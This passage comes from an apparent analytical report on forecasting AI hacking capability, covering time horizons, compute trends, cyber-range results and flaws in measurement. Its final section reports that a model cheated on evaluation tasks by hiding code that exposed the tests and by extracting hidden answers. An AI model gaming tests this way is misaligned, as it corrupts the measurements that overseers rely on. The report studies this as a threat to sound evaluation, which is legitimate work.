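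The 60% figure is uncertain. In May 2026, AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models without the 2.5-million-token cap, yet the later study estimates a 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens, longer than any task in the suite. The later study used a logistic fit that penalizes extreme parameter values. Such a fit always gives a finite horizon, but when a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The two-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks at that cap. The two-hour figure probably comes from the fitted trend line, which Mythos Preview had far exceeded.

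An attacker can also spend tokens on many short attempts instead of one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their software, mathematics and medical tasks. Splitting the same total budget over ten runs added 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it lowered the scores of the newest models on some benchmarks. They did not repeat the comparison on cyber tasks. If cyber tasks behave like other tasks in which an agent changes a computer step by step, the length of a single run matters more than the number of runs, and the trend in run length is more useful for forecasting.

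### What is known about training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold growth a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Several estimated doubling times for cyber horizons fall in or near this range, including Peters's five months, AISI's 4.7 and Lyptus's 5.7. The similarity suggests that a forecaster could use compute growth to forecast cyber horizons, expecting both to grow at about the same rate.

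The size of the final training run is a poor predictor of an individual model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, which came out half a year earlier. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned to predict text practices tasks and learns from feedback. GPT-5 still had a longer METR horizon than o3. A forecaster who ranked models by the size of their final training run would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5.

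Epoch thinks the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher when the experiments leading up to it are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Total research compute is therefore a better predictor than the compute used in the final training run, but it is harder to observe. Post-training also makes cyber capability harder to predict from compute, since two models with the same training compute could differ widely in hacking ability if only one had practiced on security puzzles.

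Public compute estimates also don't cover the models that matter most. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27. Either no company had trained a larger model in that year or, more likely, outsiders did not know how large the newest closed models were. Without a compute estimate for Mythos Preview, no one outside Anthropic can tell how much of its jump above the cyber trend came from scale and how much from other changes.

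Future growth in training compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI calculates that companies have made training runs 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that this accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends companies would reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Unless they compensate by using more chips at once, growth would then fall from fivefold a year to between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold, depending on whether one removes a third of the growth on a log scale or divides by 1.4.

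### From compute growth to horizon growth

To turn a compute trend into a horizon, a forecaster needs an equation that connects them. Whitfill and colleagues derive theirs from effective training compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. They allow for good ideas becoming harder to find as the field advances. After a transition of some months, algorithmic quality grows at r times the rate of experimental compute, where r depends on how productive the experiments are. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, the result is

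horizon growth = γ · (1 + r) · compute growth

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of more training compute, and r is the effect of the better algorithms that more experiments produce.

The theory works only if γ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. They mostly inferred each model's horizon from its benchmark scores, and for Llama they also measured it directly, though roughly, on METR's tasks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of family and benchmark. That rose to 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size. The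 line bent slightly downward at the top, and they had data from only two families, so they do not treat the result as decisive.

The test does not show whether γ is the same for hacking. An evaluator could find out by giving the same CTF tasks to models of several sizes from one family. A compute slowdown would slow the growth of cyber horizons more than that of software horizons if larger models gained more on these tasks than on programming, and less if they gained less.

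Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's compute projections, which grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. In the resulting forecast, the 50% software horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher reliability, because models reach those milestones later, after growth has slowed. Slower growth would also lengthen cyber's lag behind software. If cyber horizons are a quarter as long as software horizons, cyber trails by eight months when horizons double every four months, and by 16 months if growth is half as fast.

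Kwa and colleagues also expect limits on compute to slow horizon growth, though only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. They add that once horizons reach tens of hours, AI systems could take over a large part of AI research and speed it up, which would make horizons grow faster. Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves out this effect.

The equation fits recent years less well than the years it was derived from. On METR's January 2026 suite, horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, but Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute for all the years since 2020. Epoch also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since. If horizons were proportional to compute, their growth should not have sped up while growth in the computing power sold slowed.

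Part of the explanation may be the tokens spent on each attempt. Whitfill and colleagues count compute for training and experiments but not for running the finished model. Reasoning models use far more tokens on a task than earlier models, and METR's budgets are large enough to allow this. The resulting gain appears in the equation as better algorithms. Because it came from a one-time change in how models work as well as from larger budgets, a forecaster who attributes all of it to training compute will expect too much from the next increase in that compute.

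### Using compute in a cyber forecast

As long as compute grows at a constant rate, the equation gives the same dates as extending the cyber trend. Estimates of how many times cyber horizons have doubled per doubling of training compute range from 0.5 (Lyptus since 2019) to 1.1 (AISI's February estimate). These ratios are calculated from the measured doubling times, so they cannot show which doubling time is right.

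The equation is useful when a forecaster has reason to expect a change in compute. On Lyptus's trend since 2024, the 50% horizon reaches 40 hours about 21 months after early 2026. If longer training runs immediately stopped adding compute and nothing replaced them, the doubling time would rise from 5.7 months to between 7.2 and 8.6 months, and the horizon would reach 40 hours 26 to 31 months after early 2026. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a company that cannot lengthen its training runs can use the spare chips for experiments.

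The token budget shifts the date by about as much, and this effect is based on direct cyber measurements. The same trend reaches 40 hours in 11 months (early 2027) if it starts from GPT-5.3 Codex's 10.5 hours at 10 million tokens, and in 21 months (late 2027) if it starts from 3.1 hours at 2 million. A forecast without a stated token budget is therefore ambiguous by most of a year, even if the growth rate is fixed. The right budget depends on whose attacks the forecast concerns. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-funded groups could do, while results at low budgets show what everyone else could do.

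Neither training compute nor inference compute predicts a sudden jump by a single model. Companies do not reliably publish the training compute of their newest systems, post-training can raise hacking skill without a matching rise in total compute, and the relation between tokens and success is measured by testing a model that already exists. Forecasters can use compute to estimate how much a known model gains from longer runs and how the date of a milestone moves if growth slows, but they still need cyber tests to find the starting horizon and the growth rate.

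## How well did trend forecasts predict the cyber results of 2026?

The cyber trends that researchers had fitted by February 2026 underestimated the capability of models released from April onward. The size of the gap is harder to estimate because those models solved nearly all the tasks in the tests used to fit the trends.

### Testing AISI's trend lines

AISI's own series allows the fairest test, since the tasks, the human times and the cap of 2.5 million tokens stayed the same. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 6.3 months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, AISI's two doubling times give these forecasts for that date:

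8 months: 16 · 2^(6.3 / 8) = 28 minutes

4.7 months: 16 · 2^(6.3 / 4.7) = 40 minutes

Mythos Preview instead solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every run. With β at 0.6, the typical steepness on METR's tasks, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes has a 32% chance of solving an eight-hour task. Models tend to solve a given task either every time or never, so it is safer to count the result as six successes, one per task, than as thirty, one per run. Even then, the chance of solving all six is about one in a thousand, or about one in 4,000 on the eight-month line.

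The same formula gives a cautious lower limit of 2.7 hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. A model with that horizon would have only a 5% chance of solving all six tasks, so the true horizon was probably longer. The 4.7-month line does not reach 2.7 hours until January 2027, and the eight-month line does not reach it until December 2027. Mythos Preview was therefore at least nine months ahead of the faster forecast.

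Sonnet 4.5 may be the wrong starting point, since a trend line need not pass through any one model's result. But for a line with a 4.7-month doubling time to reach 2.7 hours in April 2026, it would have had to be at about 63 minutes in September 2025, four times Sonnet 4.5's measured horizon. The doubling time matters less over such a short period. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives forecasts between 38 and 46 minutes.

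The lower limit depends much more on β. If β is 0.3, the limit falls from 2.7 hours to 53 minutes, which is barely above the trend. A β that low is plausible. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks with up to 50 million tokens. If those tasks overlap with the ones used to estimate the horizon, many of its failures were on tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Task length would then be a poor predictor of whether the model will succeed, and its horizon would mean little. We can safely conclude that Mythos Preview beat the forecast, but the nine-month figure depends on a curve that AISI could not check.

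Epoch AI found a similar result on its own index, the Cyber ECI, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend line. The index includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, so the two results are not fully independent. Epoch AI traces much of the jump to the two ranges, two benchmarks of exploit writing (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), and a set of flawed financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Epoch AI, some observers saw no jump because several early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

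### Why Peters's forecast can't be checked against Lyptus's results

Peters's forecast is even further from Lyptus's result, but that is because the two studies disagree about where the models started, not because of a forecasting error. Lyptus measured 3.2 hours in February 2026, about ten times what Peters's trend gives for that month. But extending Lyptus's recent trend backward gives about 70 minutes for mid-2025, nearly 12 times the six minutes that Peters measured.

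The tasks, the human times and the limits on each attempt all changed between the two studies. Testing Peters's forecast would require running the 2026 models on his tasks under his limits. His growth rate has been more accurate than his starting point, because his doubling time of five months is close to the 5.7 and 4.7 months that Lyptus and AISI later found for recent models.

### The simulated networks

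The most widely reported results of the spring came from AISI's ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck among that network's ordinary office computers and had not reached the industrial equipment.

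| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | not completed (16 of 32 steps on average) | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 (17 steps on average) | not reported |
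| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | not completed (3 of 5 flags at best) |

AISI concluded from the two versions of Mythos Preview that capability can jump without a new release. The new completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence for this than the results on The Last Ones, which are weak because two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

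The results on the cyber ranges do not clearly contradict the trend, because AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens on them, 40 times the cap behind the trend line. On the 4.7-month line, a frontier model of April 2026 has a 50% horizon of about 3.3 hours at 2.5 million tokens. If the horizon doubles 0.6 to 0.7 times each time the token budget doubles, it reaches 30 to 44 hours at 100 million tokens. The Last Ones, one of the ranges, takes a human expert about 20 hours, so a forecaster who had made this adjustment would have expected Mythos Preview to complete it more than half the time.

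The same adjustment gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 22 to 32 hours, but Opus 4.6 did not complete the range in ten attempts. So an attack on a network is harder for AI models than puzzles that take people equally long, and a horizon measured on puzzles overstates what models can do in chained attacks. The increase from no completions by February's model to three or six in ten attempts by April's is still large, but there was no trend for the ranges to compare it with.

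### Results for later models

Results from models released after May may show whether the spring jump was a one-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. In the Firefox 147 test, a model receives known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and must turn one into a working exploit. In OSS-Fuzz, it must find its own flaw in open-source software. ExploitBench has 16 milestones for exploiting each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The last milestone, running any code the attacker chooses, counts as a full exploit.

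| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of the program | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
| ExploitBench, share of milestones | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
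| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. On AISI's ranges, which depend more on planning and weaknesses such as reused passwords, Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models. AISI also tested Opus 5 on a newer range, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, although the Mythos models completed more steps on average.

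UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The model completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts but wrote no full exploits for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, where the most cyber-capable models averaged 20. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed The Last Ones, the best in seven of ten attempts, so the range was becoming too easy to separate the leading models.

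The next large jump came with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. On that version, Astra still ran its own code far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens.

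Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides an outside check, though Irregular did the assessment with OpenAI. In FrontierCyber, its hardest test, a model tries to break into current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
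| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The odds of success rose 3.5-fold on FrontierCyber and 3.9-fold on CyScenarioBench. If β is 0.6 on these tests, each gain is equivalent, by a rough conversion, to a little over two doublings of the horizon, or about ten months of growth at 4.7 months per doubling. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring, so the two models were less than half a year apart. That value of β is a guess, but it would have to be more than twice as high for the gains to fit the February trend.

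The FrontierCyber scores also show how hard it is to predict what a model will find difficult. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but Sol scored almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular found no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw it break out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and take full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular and OpenAI tested different targets and probably gave the model different amounts of help.

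Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from the same month, matches or beats Mythos 5 on its cyber tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them. In December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's best-protected range, on every completed run. After three further capability gains in eight months, the spring results no longer look like an isolated break from the trend.

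### Did general measures jump too?

General measures of AI ability rose much less in April than the cyber tests did. The general ECI stayed near its trend. On METR's software tasks, the best 80% horizon rose from 1.5 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 to about 3.1 hours with Mythos Preview. That is about one doubling, which would take 4.2 months at the rate AISI fitted to METR's data. The two models came out only two months apart, so software ability was also ahead of its trend, but not by much.

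AISI's fit suggests that Mythos Preview was less far ahead of the trend on software tasks than on cyber tests. Adding the model shortened the software doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. A single new point moves a fitted line only a little, so the small change does not by itself show that the model was ordinary. If the fit contained eight earlier models, evenly spaced from September 2024, Mythos Preview had to be about 0.4 doublings above the old line to change the slope this much. That is roughly two months of progress, or between one and three months after allowing for rounding in the two published doubling times. On the cyber tests, the model was seven months ahead by Epoch's estimate and at least nine by the calculation from AISI's long tasks.

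A forecaster who watched only general measures would therefore have seen a model arrive slightly ahead of trend and missed most of the jump in cyber capability. Mythos Preview stood out from earlier strong models less clearly in METR's chart than in the exploit tests.

### Explaining the jump

AISI's tests had reached their ceiling, so nobody can say how far Mythos Preview was above the trend. The ceiling does not explain why the model was above it, since scores also jumped on tests with plenty of room left, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A ceiling more often hides progress. For example, Irregular's short tasks, on which Sol already scored 85% to 94% in two of three categories, showed little difference between Sol and Astra, while FrontierCyber showed a large one.

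On long tasks, a small gain in reliability can also make a large difference to the final result. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 93% of the time completes the attack in 10% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 52%. Exploit writing shows the same pattern. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of ExploitBench milestones reached rose from 40% to 70%, while the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99. Such jumps began before Mythos Preview. In March, AISI noted that success on Irregular's hard tasks had gone from near zero to roughly 60%.

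The threshold effect explains much of the sharp rise in completion rates but less of the departure from AISI's trend, because time horizons are designed to account for such effects. In the 32-step example, the error rate per step falls from 7% to 2%. If errors occur at a constant rate per hour of work, the horizon grows 3.5-fold, which is 1.8 doublings, or more than eight months of progress on the February trend. The threshold effect does not explain why each step becomes that much more reliable.

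Training aimed at security would explain why cyber scores rose more than software scores. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks and attributes the model's skill to general improvement. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, so a model does not need special training to carry out that kind of attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice from August, describes significant advances by Astra in both programming and cyber security. General improvement could explain those advances too, though OpenAI could also have trained Astra on both.

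Exploit writing is harder to explain by general improvement, because models of similar general ability can differ widely at it. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, yet Mythos 5 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 88% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52%. A forecast based on a general index would have given the two models nearly the same score. The difference could come from model size, more practice with the low-level code that exploits manipulate, or deliberate security training. The published tests cannot separate these causes.

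Much of the jump could also come from using a more expensive model, because AISI caps tokens rather than spending. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. For the same money, an Opus model could use five times as many tokens, which would lengthen its horizon by about 1.5 doublings, or seven months of progress. The security company XBOW found something similar when it compared models at equal cost. Mythos Preview was the most accurate, but an agent based on GPT-5.5 often matched or beat it for less money when given more time. However, price is only a rough measure of compute, and it doesn't explain Astra's results. Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber were much cheaper than Sol's, although both models have the same price per token.

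The size of the jump may also depend partly on which skill the tests measure. Epoch AI found strong evidence for a leap in exploiting known flaws and much weaker evidence for one in finding new flaws. Companies using Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of network software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The Cyber ECI consists mostly of exploit tests, so its seven-month figure applies to exploiting flaws.

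A faster general trend explains the remaining one to three months in April, and it may matter more for the later models. The best-supported explanation of the April jump is that general progress made models reliable enough to finish long chains of steps, and that the Mythos models were also unusually good at writing exploits, at a higher price. Forecasters could have predicted the gain in reliability from software trends, though not its exact timing, but they had no general measure from which to predict the skill at writing exploits.

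### The record of published forecasts

Few people published cyber forecasts precise enough to check. Dean's *Security Forecast* for *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is the best of them because it gave numbers and dates.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | April 2025 | A model solves 80% of Cybench by December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset in late 2025 |
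| Dean | April 2025 | A model solves all of Cybench by December 2026 | Mythos Preview solved nearly all of it in April 2026 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Hacking horizon of 5 hours by December 2026 | Reached in April 2026 by Dean's own conversion |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Open |
| Peters | July 2025 | 50% horizon of one hour in late 2026 | Not testable on other studies' tasks |
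| AISI's February trend, extended | February 2026 | 80% horizon of about 40 minutes in April 2026 | Probably more than 2.7 hours |

Dean's forecast was right about the end of 2025 but about eight months too slow after that. It was for the leading company's best internal model, which may have been ahead of anything the public had seen, so the true error could be larger. His score for the hacking horizon is less impressive than the table suggests, because nobody has measured that horizon directly. It is calculated from the Cybench result using his own assumption that a perfect score equals a five-hour horizon. His steepest predictions are for 2027 and can't be checked yet.

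According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to what the NCSC thought unlikely. But the NCSC was forecasting what real attackers would build and use, and a controlled test of a closely guarded model does not settle whether that forecast was right.

The quantitative forecasts that missed were too low, as Cotra's software forecast and the trend that Malo and colleagues tested on past data had been. A forecaster in early 2026 who corrected for this pattern by making every predicted date earlier would have done better on cyber too, but four or five cases are too few to say by how much.

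Forecasts of how far open-weight models trail closed ones have held up better. Lyptus had estimated a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, and AISI later found a lag of four to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.2. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, which had come out a little over five months earlier. The lag in exploit writing may be longer. Kimi K3 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench, whereas Mythos Preview had often written them three months earlier.

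## How far can the underlying measurements be trusted?

Every cyber forecast relies on a measured horizon and a measured doubling time, and both come from tests with known flaws. A flaw changes the doubling time only if it affects new models more or less than old ones. Suppose a series covers T months and N doublings, and the newest horizon is too long by e doublings while the oldest is right. The true doubling time is then roughly

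T / (N − e)

Cyber series are short, so errors in measuring the newest models change the estimated doubling time much more than they would in a longer series. AISI's February 2026 series covers about 15 months and 3.2 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If its newest time horizon were 50% too long, or 0.58 doublings, the true doubling time would be 5.8 months. The same error at the end of METR's series since 2019, which covers about 12 doublings in 78 months, would change the doubling time only from 6.5 to 6.8 months.

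### Too few long tasks

Only six of AISI's cyber tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already calls the suite "nearly saturated".

When a model rarely fails, the data barely limit how long its horizon could be, as AISI's error bars show. AISI computes them by resampling its tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. Within the token cap, GPT-5.5 had a perfect record on all but one of the six longest tasks. A random draw as large as the suite misses any given task about 37% of the time, so in more than a third of the draws GPT-5.5 never fails on a long task. In those draws, the refitted curve crosses 80% far beyond 12 hours, where no data constrain it. AISI's outer band leaves out only the highest 2.5%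 of draws, so the draws without failures set its upper edge. The lower edge moves much less, because a model with a short horizon would have failed several of the long tasks.

Adding long tasks to a suite narrows the interval around a model's estimated time horizon only until stronger models arrive. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, released the next month, it was 5.5 times the estimate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) had the same problem when it applied METR's method to 50 mathematical programming puzzles from a website. Only three or four of the puzzles took people longer than the strongest models' 50% horizons, and the 90% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

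When a model solves nearly all of an evaluator's tasks, the estimate of its time horizon can be too high or too low. This saturation tends to make growth look too slow, because evaluators leave out the models they cannot measure. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months excludes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that were too capable for its tasks to measure.

### Errors in the human times

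Peters took his longest task times from the first solve times in Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024). The fastest of many teams is much faster than a typical expert, even if all the teams are equally skilled. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, or a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time. The lowest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so if 100 teams varied as much as METR's contractors, the fastest would need about a seventh of the typical time (exp(2.5 · 0.78) ≈ 7). This effect alone could produce most of the tenfold gap that Peters found between cyber and software horizons.

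First solve times probably distort the doubling time as well, because more teams can solve an easy puzzle than a hard one. By the same calculation, the fastest of 1,000 teams is about 12 times faster than a typical team, and the fastest of ten is about three times faster. First solve times therefore understate the length of easy puzzles more than that of hard ones. If a puzzle solved by 1,000 teams and one solved by ten have true times six doublings apart, their first solve times are almost eight doublings apart. A true doubling time of 6.5 months would then be measured as about five months.

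A different definition of human time gives a much longer cyber horizon. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) analyzed a public hacking contest from March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside more than 8,000 human teams. They counted the time from a team's first access to a puzzle until it submitted the flag. Measured against the median participant, the agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour, ten times what Peters found for the best models a few months later. The estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude when they counted only the better teams as experts. Part of the difference from Peters could come from the agents, since the team behind the best one had spent about 500 hours developing its software.

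METR says that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because its contractors don't know the project when they start. This would make its horizons too long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. The testers' pay may affect the measurements too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, defines the horizon by where a model's success curve crosses that of the human testers. If well-paid people did twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would be only 36 minutes. The projected date at which models match people would move much less, from early to late 2026.

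Many of the human task times are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 29% of METR's tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The share is highest among the long tasks, where it matters most. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks. Where METR had both estimates and measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates from the same evaluator can also change. An AISI study of models released up to February 2026 put the range The Last Ones at 14 hours of expert work, while the later reports on Mythos Preview gave about 20.

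Random errors like these can also bias the result. The longest estimates in a noisy list are more likely to be too high, so solving those tasks gives a model too long a horizon. METR tested for this by adding extra noise to its task times, recording how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7.6, a difference of 0.65 doublings, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The method is so uncertain that METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

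This bias appears only in the newest models, so it makes growth look faster than it is. If Lyptus's newest 50% horizon were too long by the same 0.65 doublings, correcting it would raise the doubling time since 2024 from 5.7 to 6.8 months. AISI's trend would not have this problem because it uses the 80% horizon, which noise in the task times shortens for old and new models alike.

Estimates of how long the long tasks take may be biased as well as noisy. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported a warning from Tom Cunningham, a member of its staff, that consistently overestimating or underestimating these times could make growth in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. Resampling tasks or runs would not reveal this bias.

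### When success barely falls with task length

The steepness β is typically 0.6 on METR's tasks, and METR excludes benchmarks on which most models have a β below 0.25. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 50% and 80% horizons are ln(4) / β doublings apart. The table compares β = 0.6 with β = 0.25 for a model with a 50% horizon of three hours.

| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
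| Factor by which the odds of success fall when task length doubles | 1.82 | 1.28 |
| Ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon | 5 | 47 |
| 80% horizon | 36 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Change in the 50% horizon if the success rate is off by ten points | 1.6-fold | 3.1-fold |

A measured success rate can easily be off by ten points. If a model solves half of 30 tasks of about the right length, the standard error is nine points. With β at 0.25, one unrepresentative set of tasks could therefore triple the measured horizon or cut it to a third.

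A low but constant β doesn't bias the doubling time, but it makes the estimate much noisier. If β falls as models improve, the 50% horizon grows faster than the 80% horizon, so their doubling times differ. METR found a steady β on its own suite, but a falling one on sets of science and video questions as models approached the maximum score. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores, METR calculated that the model would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which it considers useless as a horizon. On cyber tasks, by contrast, Peters (2025) reports that task length explained success about as well as statisticians usually expect of a good fit. However, his models were far from solving all the tasks, so it is unknown whether β stays steady for models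 that solve almost all of them.

A few failures on very easy tasks can also distort the slope of METR's fitted curve. The curve predicts that a strong model almost never fails a one-minute task, so when the model does fail one, the fit flattens the whole curve to make that failure more likely. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this test, so the distortion also makes recent growth look too fast.

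Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaced METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the two-to-30-minute range quickly, so the doubling time from that period may be too short to apply to longer tasks. AISI's 80% horizon for Sonnet 4.5, 16 minutes, falls within this range. If difficulty rises as unevenly on cyber tasks as on software tasks, some of the growth in cyber horizons up to that point required little improvement in capability.

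### Cheating and familiar tasks

In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard agent program. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

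| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is about 19 months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the horizon too short, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success makes the horizon too long. Discarding the runs removes the data on several of the long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

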